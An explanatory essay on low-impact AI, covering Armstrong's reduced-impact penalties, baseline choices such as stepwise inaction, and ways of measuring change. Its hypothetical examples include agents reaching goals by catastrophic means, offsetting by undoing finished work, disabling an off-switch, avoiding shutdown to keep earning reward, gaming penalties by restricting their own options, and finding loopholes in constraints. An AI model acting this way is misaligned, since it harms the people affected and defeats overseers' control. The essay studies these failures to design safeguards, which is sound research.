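# Low-impact AI: penalising an agent's effects on the world without defining which effects are bad

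## The asteroid problem and the case for low impact

A low-impact AI carries out a task while leaving the rest of the world much as it would have been without the AI. Its designers give it the task together with a penalty for changing more than the task needs. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It responds to the worry that a very capable system with a harmless-sounding goal could do enormous damage while pursuing it. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed many of the early versions between 2012 and 2015. The older name is "reduced impact", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it "domesticity", as Armstrong (2013) notes in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. The idea is attractive because "change little" looks easier to define than "do this and cause no harm", which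 seems to require a full account of what people value.

Armstrong's standard example is an asteroid on course for the Earth. A laser could deflect it, but nobody knows exactly where to point the laser, and a powerful AI could work out the coordinates. Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* (2013) gives an earlier version with a comet, a giant laser on the moon, and an AI that can move about freely, so that only its own goals keep it from doing other things. The operators want the AI to produce the coordinates and then turn itself off. They do not want it to seize every telescope and data centre on the planet to gain one more decimal place, or to take over the power grid to make sure the laser fires.

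### Why the instruction is hard to write

Even a modest goal can lead a powerful AI to do great harm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), the fullest statement of the proposal, starts with an AI that has the job of filtering spam from one email account. A weak system will sort the messages, but one strong enough to shut down the internet could stop the spam that way instead. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to cure one person's cancer could achieve it by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Neither outcome requires malice, because the goal covers only spam or cancer and leaves the AI free to use anything else as a means.

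The usual fix is to add clauses saying that the AI must not kill anyone or inadvertently cause a death, then that it must not imprison people, make them less happy or less free, or leave them feeling less free. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this list has to grow with the AI's power, because a stronger system has more ways to reach its goal and each new way may need its own prohibition. The instruction "Deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is short only because "undue" stands in for the whole list.

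Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made the same point with a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own a device that brings about whatever outcome you specify. You wish for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

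*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an everyday example of the problem, in which a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. The designer could penalise breaking the vase, but would also have to think of everything else the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. The designer's actual intention is closer to "move the box, subject to common sense". *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why the second half of that instruction is much harder to specify than the first. It splits an agent's reward into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the environment in general. The designer built the agent for the task and can foresee most of what matters for it, but the environmental part has to cover everything else that might happen.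 The paper connects this with the frame problem of classical AI, which is the difficulty of stating everything an action is supposed to leave unchanged.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's real preferences the score must contain before the agent is safe. The bound is a product of two factors. One grows with the information needed to specify a single safe outcome. The other is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must specify, since circumstances may make any given one unreachable. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. Designers can patch any one failure once they have spotted it, but there are too many to spot in advance. The theorem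 assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which is not true of real preferences, and an extension to clusters of similar outcomes only partly relaxes this assumption. The theorem is therefore better read as a precise model of the worry than as an estimate of its size.

Anyone who uses current language models may find this odd, because a model asked whether shutting down the internet is a reasonable way to filter spam will answer no. Yudkowsky addressed this point in a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024. The note says that the essay is about how complicated human values are, and hence how much a designer must get into a system's goals, and that it makes no claim about what a superintelligence could understand or predict. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls the designer's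 predicament "specification uncertainty". The paper assumes that people could write out their preferences as a computer program given enough time, but that they don't know which program it would be until they have done the work.

Armstrong calls a notion like "undue impact" a hard concept, meaning one that people apply easily but cannot state precisely enough to program. In 2015 a sceptical commenter asked what was gained by his elaborate scheme for the asteroid. Armstrong replied that he wanted to get useful behaviour out of an AI without having to spell out a hard concept. An order to deflect the asteroid with no "undue impact" on everything else contains one. "Reduced impact" seemed easier to define, and "false belief" was much easier still. It seemed possible to combine these two into something people want without ever defining that thing directly.

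A false belief here means that the AI acts as if some stated event had happened, whatever its evidence. The event can be as simple as a signal failing to travel down a wire, so there is little room to define it wrongly. Armstrong's proposed combination divides the aiming of the laser between two AIs. The reply is hedged ("seems easier"), and it could fail in two ways. A workable definition of low impact might need the hard concept after all, or the definition might work but the combination might not deflect the asteroid.

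### Task minus penalty

Two standard tools express the bet mathematically. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent cannot know how things will turn out, it also needs a probability distribution over futures, which gives each future a probability based on what the agent knows and does. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

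*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) used these tools to suggest what low impact might be. Someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue cannot predict its moves, but can predict that they will lose. Likewise, if a powerful AI is acting in the world, its goal is the most informative thing anyone could know about the future. An AI therefore has low impact if knowing about it hardly helps to predict the future. The paper proposes computing two distributions over future worlds, one assuming the AI operates and one assuming it never does, and penalising the difference between them.

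Armstrong and Levinstein write the resulting goal as

U = u − μR

Here u is the task utility, which measures how well the agent has done its assigned job. For the asteroid, u could be 1 if the coordinates are right to within some tolerance and 0 otherwise. R is the impact penalty, which grows as the world with the AI departs from the world without it. The penalty weight μ sets how much task utility the agent will give up to avoid a unit of impact, and choosing μ is a separate problem. The agent maximises U. Lindner and colleagues use the same formula for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards at each step. They write λ for the weight and subtract a measured distance between the current state and a baseline state.

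The formula works only if u has an upper bound. If u counted paperclips without limit, some number of paperclips would outweigh any impact penalty for strip-mining the Earth, and an AI able to make that many would go ahead. A larger μ would only raise the number needed. If u instead runs from 0 to 1, any plan with an expected μR above 1 has a negative expected score. The agent would rather do nothing, which gives u = 0, R = 0 and so U = 0. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* made this argument in reply to the objection that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise would exert huge power in minimising it. The commenter added that the argument requires a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for the dangerous plans while leaving some useful plan with a positive score.

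*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* considers an AI whose task utility, u, is 1 if at least one paperclip gets built and 0 otherwise. The AI has roughly three options: do nothing; build a paperclip or two, with u close to 1 and the penalty R close to 0; or take over the universe to be as certain as possible that a paperclip exists. With invented numbers, and μ set to 1, the modest plan might have an expected u of 0.99 and an R of 0.01, for a total of 0.98. The takeover might raise the expected u to 0.9999, but with an R of 5 its total is about −4. The takeover's only benefit is extra certainty, which can add at most 0.01 to the modest plan's expected u.

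This explains a further condition in Armstrong and Levinstein, that the agent should be able to get close to the maximum of u easily. If u is capped at a thousand paperclips but the workshop can make only ten, the cap has no effect, because below it more resources still mean more utility. They add that R has no upper bound, which is true of penalties in general but not of every penalty they propose. One is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the weight μ has to be large enough to make the penalty effective.

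A formula of this kind has some theoretical support. Marklund and colleagues, who showed how much information a safe score would need, also study an agent penalised for departing from a default way of behaving, which is chosen without knowing the environment or what people want. They prove that for any limit on the information designers supply, some score and some penalty strength do better on average than the default. The result requires that, among defaults that look equally good in advance, some turn out better than others. The proof shows only that such a combination exists, and the penalty is for unusual behaviour, whereas Armstrong's is for changes to the world. Still, in this case restraining the agent partly substitutes for a complete statement of values.

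Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge two remaining problems. The first is defining R at all. Every action, and every failure to act, has effects that never entirely stop. If the AI runs, the US president's atoms will end up slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. R should not count this shift, but it should count the AI escaping and eliminating humanity. These effects obviously differ in importance, but importance itself seems hard to define.

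The second problem is getting useful work out of an agent that minimises R. Without the AI, the asteroid hits, so saving the planet would be a huge departure from the world R is measured against. Even with no asteroid, *Reduced impact AI* observes that correctly answering one question could have a massive effect, because people would rush to build more AIs and write philosophical papers about them. An agent that gives R enough weight will therefore not answer.

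Nobody can list in advance all the bad effects to rule out, but people often know quite exactly which good effect they want. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that people may therefore be able to allow that one effect. But "the right coordinates" may be less exact than it sounds. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), argued that if people already have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe system that only does mathematics can solve it for them. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, then even "correct x-coordinate" can be dangerous, because the AI may find a way to influence the world that nobody intended.

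### Low impact and low side effects

Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, thinks the vase and the asteroid call for penalties that weight variables differently. Both approaches can take a huge number of variables (stock prices, air pressure, a film's odds of winning an Oscar), give each a weight, and penalise large deviations from a baseline, the course of events chosen for comparison.

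Suppose one variable is the average surface temperature of Venus, and it rises by one degree while an AI is working on a cure for cancer. Anyone would accept this trivial side effect in exchange for the cure, and an AI trained to avoid harmful side effects should too. But for a low-impact AI the same rise is a disaster, and Armstrong would probably give it more weight than anything on Earth. Only an immensely powerful agent could heat a planet, so if the AI has warmed Venus, the containment has already failed.

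The temperature on Venus is on the list because a runaway AI would disturb it, and nobody has to care about it for it to be useful. Low impact might therefore avoid hard concepts, since designers need only find variables that such an AI would disturb, which may be easier than finding variables that matter to people. But variables chosen to detect planetary-scale changes may miss a broken vase. They would also barely register the death of one patient, so the AI that cures a woman's cancer by killing her might not be penalised. Low impact of this kind limits how far the damage from a badly written u can spread, but it doesn't correct u.

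Armstrong also contrasts the baselines for low impact and low side effects. A low-impact AI can match its baseline exactly by doing nothing, but an AI designed for low side effects might have as its baseline a world with no cancer and no terrible consequences, which it may be unable to reach. It then has to trade some shortfalls against others, perhaps in ways nobody would like. In Armstrong's example, an AI takes control of every human brain, which slightly worsens the variable for metal in people's heads, and then directs everyone's behaviour to bring all the other variables closer to the ideal. Later work has mostly dropped the distinction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for instance, classes Armstrong and Levinstein's paper as work on avoiding side effects.

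Yudkowsky has given the best reason to hope that "low impact" is easier to define than "no bad effects". "Disturb fewer things" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas which variables it must not disturb depends on what people value, and that has no such simple core. A list of harms is also a blacklist, so it fails as soon as the AI gains an ability that the list's writers had not considered. A general aversion to large effects would cover the new ability too.

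Yudkowsky cautioned that nobody had stated this core, even semi-formally. The obvious attempt, to affect as few variables as possible, fails because every movement has some minute gravitational influence on everything it can ever reach. Every action therefore gets the maximum penalty, and a penalty that is the same for all actions cannot affect which one the agent picks. Yudkowsky judged that most of Armstrong's early suggestions had been refuted, though he counted even that as progress over staring blankly at the problem. Some years later, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the field in *Low-impact agency*. They repeated the hope that low impact would be easier to instil than the full range of human values, but still found a formal definition elusive.

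## Choosing the world to compare against

Every impact penalty measures how much an AI has changed the world against a baseline, which is what the world would have been like otherwise. Definitions of harm also depend on a comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes one definition on which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it, and formalises another that scores an AI's decision against a stated baseline decision. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. For example, a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer has made no difference if the baseline is a beach with no lifeguard, but has made a terrible difference if it is a lifeguard who does the job. Designers of an impact penalty have to choose the baseline in advance, and each of the usual choices gives the agent some unwanted incentive.

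### An AI that never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein define "the world without the AI" precisely using the signal that switches the AI on. The signal travels down a wire that runs through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, while ¬X is the event that the signal fails and the AI stays off. The AI has low impact if the future given X is not too different from the future given ¬X.

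The gas gives the AI some chance of failing to start, which the baseline needs in order to be well defined. The probability of some future given ¬X is the probability of that future and ¬X together, divided by the probability of ¬X. If the AI were certain to start, this would mean dividing by zero. Any chance of failure above zero avoids the problem, and the size of that chance cancels out in the division, so the designers can make failure as rare as they like.

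*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) faces the same limit with a different method. It proposes asking a purely predictive AI what would happen if its answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted the answer at once. The question makes sense as long as the imagined case is consistent with what the AI has learned. If the case flatly contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could pass as correct.

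Armstrong and Levinstein would also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running. If they could, they would react, and the two worlds would differ before the AI had decided anything. The penalty, rather than the box, is supposed to contain the AI.

People's reactions can also distort the baseline. If the builders find out that the AI stayed off, they will doubt their estimate of how rarely the signal fails, and will probably press the switch again. The baseline then contains an AI that started slightly late, and whatever that AI does counts as normal. Making the failure rarer doesn't help, because a rarer failure is stronger evidence that something is wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this in a footnote and cite other methods of Armstrong's that might make the AI disregard such reactions, but they leave the details open. They also note that conditioning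 on ¬X brings in whatever ¬X is evidence for, and that comparing what the switch-on event causes might be better, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

This baseline is a distribution over possible futures, which helps when the environment is chaotic. Weather and similar processes diverge after the slightest disturbance, so comparing two individual histories will show a huge difference whatever the agent does. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities averaged over every disturbance the agent did not cause. In 2021, they knew of nobody who had built a penalty that does this.

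But averaging lets an agent offset harm it causes against harm it prevents. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine an agent in a room where a person walks in and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person nor break the vase itself. Yet an agent that stopped the person every time and then broke the vase itself one time in ten would match the average. They prefer to compare each outcome with what would have happened given the same luck. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, but they see no clear way to do it outside a simulation.

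### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

Work on reinforcement learning has mostly replaced the switch-on event with baselines that are easier to compute. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests three of them in small grid worlds with conveyor belts. In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt, so the task doesn't favour either choice. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off.

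The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started work. It works well if nothing moves except the agent. But Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that it can penalise the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands. An agent penalised for every change, whoever caused it, has a reason to prevent changes that other people or natural processes would have made, which is called interference. In the sushi example, the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it, because the sushi was uneaten at the start. The baseline causes no problem in the vase example, because the vase was whole at the start and the rescue keeps it whole.

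In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a precise test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the side-effect term, and checks whether any behaviour scores better than the default. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere, because no task remains to justify departing from the default. They proved that their own method, which rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible later tasks, passes this test in environments without randomness, provided it leaves out tasks the default would have made impossible anyway. In a version that used a neural network's estimates, the agent interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode when the method did not use the default and 0.05 times when it did.

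The obvious way to prevent interference is to compare the present with how the world would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalised for letting them eat it. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, but an idle agent is still present, and Lindner and colleagues note that its presence alone can affect the world.

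On the vase belt, however, the vase breaks in the do-nothing world. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the intact vase counts as a deviation from that world, and the agent receives a penalty at every step until the 20-step episode ends. If the penalty were 1 point per step, the agent would lose 15 points by leaving the vase safe for fifteen steps, but only one or two by putting it back on the belt straight away. The agent keeps its 50-point reward either way, so it collects the reward and then lets the vase break, which is called offsetting. An AI that had already earned its reward for deflecting an asteroid would have the same reason to steer the asteroid back.

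Lindner and colleagues trace offsetting to the way people write rewards. Designers reward the sign that a task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. They don't reward the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as the vase still being whole next week, because in all but the simplest tasks there are too many to list. The penalty then treats those consequences as side effects.

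Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At every step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing, taking everything it has already done as given. The penalty counts each effect once and is always zero for doing nothing. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | Sushi a person is about to eat | Vase about to fall off the belt |
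|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent takes it away (interference) | The agent rescues it and leaves it safe |
| Inaction from the start | The agent leaves it alone | The agent rescues it, then puts it back (offsetting) |
| Stepwise inaction | The agent leaves it alone | The agent rescues it and leaves it safe |

Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern by training simple agents with each baseline and several measures of distance, but it does not hold for every measure. One measure depends only on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. On the sushi belt, no action can restore the starting state, so every action gets the maximum penalty and the agent has no reason to interfere. Some measures that ignore reversible changes also produce no offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so carries no penalty to offset.

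Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world came to suit what people really want. The starting-state baseline assumes that things are already well arranged. Inaction from the start assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well. Stepwise inaction assumes that people and processes keep rearranging things in response to the agent. This is the most plausible of the three assumptions when people can see what the agent has done and adapt to it.

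### Effects that arrive late

Comparing one step at a time misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, so the agent isn't penalised. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalised then either. An inaction rollout fixes this. The agent simulates one future in which it takes the action and then does nothing more, and another in which it does nothing from now on. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase on the belt.

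The correction can be large. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and it is penalised for changes in its ability to stay on. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch at the first step, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second. A comparison with actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. That is 250 at the paper's default γ of 0.996. Their agent that could not simulate ahead failed this test.

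Rollouts simulate the agent doing nothing after its action, so a robot that jumps cannot take its own landing into account, as Lindner and colleagues observe. They suggest simulating the agent's actual behaviour instead.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a problem that is harder to fix. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalised for it when it opens the door. But it receives that penalty whether or not it then shuts the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase broken, so it has no reason to go back and shut the door.

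Shutting the door is also offsetting, but in this case people want it. Lindner and colleagues say the agent should undo effects that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, but leave in place the consequences of completing it, such as the vase surviving the belt. Comparing against inaction from the start encourages the agent to undo both, while comparing against stepwise inaction gives it no reason to undo either.

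Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to inaction from the start and used the task reward to protect the rescued vase. If the agent gets a point at every step at which the vase is whole, rather than once for the rescue, it no longer has a reason to smash the vase, as long as the point is worth more than the penalty for that step. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward big enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be big enough to make it preserve the finished state even when that causes other damage. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps getting reward after it finishes the task has a reason to avoid being shut down.

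They suggest drawing a causal graph of the environment, finding whatever lies downstream of the goal, and letting the agent offset everything else. This might work for tasks with a definite goal, if someone can supply the graph, but they leave open how to handle other tasks. Naiff and Goel consider a cruder compromise, in which the agent commits to a plan for a limited period and compares it with inaction over that period. The agent would shut the door on its way out. It might also undo some of its useful work within the period, and it would still miss later effects. But it would not try to reverse changes it made years ago. Reversing them could be very harmful, since people may have built their plans around those changes.

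### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues object that it probably means a crash for an agent driving a car on a highway. The problem is worst for stepwise inaction, which compares the world at every step with what would happen if the agent stopped driving at that moment. Inaction from the start is no better if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

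Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent won't necessarily let go of the wheel, since its task reward discourages that, but the penalty no longer covers smaller harms. The agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, for example, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. And if the measure counts every difference from the baseline, good or bad, keeping the car on the road is itself a large impact.

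The two groups disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues answer, in effect, that it only has to represent what happens by default, because the agent does not cause bad outcomes that occur by default and the baseline is meant to filter them out. That seems right for the sushi example, but it is much less convincing for a car whose passengers are in danger only because the agent is driving. In that case, the choice of default starts to look like a judgement about responsibility.

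Sometimes it isn't clear what doing nothing would be. A grid world has a "no-op" action that leaves everything as it is. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI does nothing by being switched off, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is hard to write down as a policy where no such action exists. For the car, following the road would be a better default, but every other job would need its own. Experts could write a safe policy for each task, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this is slow and not always possible. They consider finding a safe default an open problem that has to be solved before impact penalties can be used for tasks that need continuous control.

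### Agents that tie their own hands

Armstrong raised the separate worry that an agent with an impact penalty may have different preferences from its future self. Such an agent can gain by restricting its later choices, even in a fixed environment with no other agents.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid wants to press a blue button eight steps away. It is also penalised whenever a move changes how quickly it could reach a red button, which it has no interest in pressing. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot is penalised both as it approaches the red button and as it moves away. Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next thirty-one turns, with no direct loss of reward. It is penalised once for the block, which puts the red button out of reach. After that, the time it would need to reach the red button depends on when the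 block ends, not on where the robot walks, so the direct route adds no further penalty. With a reward of 2 for the blue button, a value of 1 for the red one and a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route scores about 0.36 without the block and about 0.41 with it. The robot never wanted to go south, and it gives up the ability only to reduce its penalty.

Armstrong presented this as a fault of the stepwise baseline, but the same trick works with the starting state and with inaction from the start. A follow-up analysis attributed the problem to the measure of impact. The agent's preferences become inconsistent when the penalty depends on the best it could do in future, and hence on which actions it has available (a dependence that also matters once an agent can build helpers). A penalty that depends only on the state of the world formally avoids the inconsistency. But a robot that welds its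 own steering has changed the state of the world, so its preferences count as consistent even though it restricts its own actions just as before.

### Defaults fixed in advance

The stepwise baseline is still used despite these objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for much the same reasons that Turner and colleagues gave: the agent is penalised only once for each action and never for doing nothing. Other proposals replace doing nothing with a more sensible comparison. Vanessa Kosoy suggested one in 2021, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, for agents that can hand any decision over to a person. It compares the agent's performance with how well things would be expected to go if the agent handed over every decision. In the car example, a human would be driving instead of no one. Because this baseline is a level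 of performance rather than a state of the world to stay close to, it requires some way of scoring how well things went.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each action its own default. The paper is about insuring AI agents that send emails, make payments and edit databases. The default for an action is the least committing step that keeps the same intent, such as saving a draft instead of sending the email, or logging a proposed change instead of deleting a table. The agent pays a toll equal to the risk of the action minus the risk of its default. A contract fixes the defaults beforehand so that the operator can't choose them to minimise the toll.

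Chen proves that the underlying risk scores are consistent over time, in the sense that if one prospect is certain to look no riskier than another tomorrow, it looks no riskier today. The proof does not address Armstrong's related concern about whether an agent would gain by restricting itself. But the toll assumes a fixed way of carrying on after the action and does not search for the agent's best future moves, and Armstrong blamed that search for the problem. The drawback is that someone has to write down a default for every kind of action. That is manageable for an office assistant with a known set of tools, but for an agent powerful enough to find actions its designers never thought of, the list would have to keep growing, much like the list of prohibitions that low impact was supposed to replace.

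## Measuring how far the whole world has changed

After choosing a baseline, designers still need a measure of how far the world has moved from it. Counting what has changed doesn't work because every action changes everything, as in Yudkowsky's gravity example, so every action gets the same penalty. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong observes that even the plant in his back garden interacts with particles all around it, so within eight minutes the atoms in the sun are in slightly different places than if the plant had belonged to another species.

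*Low impact*, a 2016 article by Yudkowsky on Arbital, a site that hosted explanations of AI alignment, warns that testing might not reveal this fault. An AI with a crude model of the world will find few links between its actions and distant objects, so it will choose plans with few apparent side effects, as its designers intended. Once it learns better physics and works out that every action affects everything, the penalty stops making any difference, and by then the AI may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

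Measuring the size of the changes helps only a little. Suppose R is the total distance between where the atoms end up and where they would have been. Weather is chaotic, so the air molecules will end up far from their baseline positions whatever the AI does. Yudkowsky points out that the AI might as well put them somewhere useful to it, for example by deliberately causing a hurricane. Restricting the measure to large objects doesn't work either. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument that an AI could realise its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass.

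Armstrong and Levinstein give an example of a large effect that should still count as low impact. On the day of a very close election, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Any number of minor things could have changed the result, and nobody could have predicted that the apricots would. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for changes that someone could predict. They set out four measures, most of which Armstrong had first sketched in 2012 and 2013. All four compare a forecast of the future given X, the event that switches the AI on, with a forecast given ¬X.

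The AI should estimate the probability of some future given X, estimate it again given ¬X, and then subtract. If it estimated the difference between the two worlds directly, chaotic effects would count as a large impact even when the AI couldn't predict them. For example, an AI that expects to move a hurricane from one place to another knows that the two worlds will differ greatly, even if it has no idea where the hurricane will go. But its separate forecasts give each coast the same small risk under X as under ¬X, so the difference between them is zero.

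### Sorting worlds by billions of variables

The AI can't compare the two forecasts one world at a time. A full description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so every world is impossible either given X or given ¬X. Coarse graining avoids this by treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein's list includes the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It would need millions or billions of entries. Each combination of values is a cell, and V_w stands for the values in world w. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one cell:

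R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Suppose there are only two variables: whether Shanghai closes up or down, and whether the pressure in Dhaka is high or low. Without the AI, the four combinations (up and high, up and low, down and high, down and low) have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. An AI that nudges these to 0.31, 0.2, 0.29 and 0.2 has an R of 0.01. If the AI instead takes over the exchange and makes it close up every day, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and R is 0.3.

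The variables can be defined roughly. "The Shanghai stock exchange" could mean the signal on a particular wire. In a world without an exchange, the wire would carry noise, but the signal would still sort worlds into cells. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only has to estimate them. Designers must leave out anything tied too closely to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity use, but they could include the whole county's use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

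Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least one variable on the list. After a takeover, it could set every variable to whatever value it liked, so the penalty has to deter it beforehand. In the discussion under the 2012 post, Armstrong suggested basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that the AI could not reduce it by restoring the variables afterwards.

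Taking the maximum over cells can miss a large change, as an example that is not in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper shows. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 different cells, none of which was possible before. The AI has replaced every possible future, but no cell's probability has changed by more than 0.001. Total variation distance, a standard alternative, is half the sum of the differences across all cells. Here it is 1, its highest possible value.

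| What the AI does to 1,000 equally likely cells | Largest difference | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one cell with a new one | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Replaces all of them with 1,000 new cells | 0.001 | 1 |
| Replaces all of them with a single new cell | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives a tiny change and a total change the same score, unless the AI also makes the future more predictable. Adding variables makes this worse because it spreads the probability over more cells. Armstrong and Levinstein, however, expect added variables to make it harder for the AI to find a high-impact plan that gets round the penalty. Armstrong's 2012 version integrated the differences over all the cells, which is total variation distance without the halving. This avoids the fault but can be far too sensitive. With a billion independent yes-or-no variables, changing each one's probability from 50% to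 50.01% produces a total variation distance above 0.99.

Later writers have often described the measure differently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, describes it as a distance between states based on differences in many variables. Naiff and Goel write it as the expected size of the largest gap between any variable and its baseline value. This version would register the replacement of all 1,000 cells if the variables changed enough. However, it averages a difference when it should subtract one forecast from another, so the hurricane problem returns. With billions of chaotic variables, two runs of a world with no AI would show a large gap somewhere.

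Commenters in 2012 also doubted that a long list of constraints would hold against a clever opponent. Armstrong said he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but wouldn't know where to start with a few million constraints from across nature and society. One commenter replied that not knowing where to look for flaws didn't count in a design's favour. He or she guessed that a much more intelligent adversary would have about a 1% chance of finding a loophole on each attempt and, trying once every few days, would succeed within a year. Others asked how the AI would come to care about the iron in the atmosphere rather than the reading on an iron sensor. Armstrong accepted that the method would probably fail without a decent model of the world, but thought iron was much easier to define than love.

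### What people would learn from knowing that the AI is on

Coarse graining treats any two cells as completely different, so a small rise in air pressure counts as much as an empty planet. Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring how important it is to know that the AI is on, which takes account of what is at stake. In his 2012 post, Armstrong supposes that some intricate pattern of lights and sounds can hack the human mind. In a world without a powerful AI, this fact is less important than the name of the next US president. If a superintelligent AI is about to take over, it is more important, because the AI can exploit it and nobody will live to see the election.

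The 2015 formula tests importance with a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores the world in its own way:

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S within F of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

E stands for expected value, F is a large set of facts about the world, and S is any selection from those facts. Suppose one function in 𝒰 is the share of today's rainforest still standing in 2100. If its expected value is 0.7 with the AI off and 0.1 with it on, R is at least 0.6. The AI has low impact only if learning that it is on hardly changes the expected value of any function in 𝒰, whichever facts in F you already know. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI could choose a 𝒰 likely to contain everything people care about, and that designers could add other functions in case it has gaps.

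R depends heavily on which functions 𝒰 contains. If 𝒰 contained only the number of people alive, an AI could replace a future in which half of humanity certainly survives with a coin toss that decides whether everyone survives or no one does. The expected number would stay the same, so R would be zero. Adding more functions would fix this, but none of them may depend merely on whether the AI is running. For example, a function that is 1 when the AI's processor is warm and 0 when it is cold would bring R close to 1 for every action.

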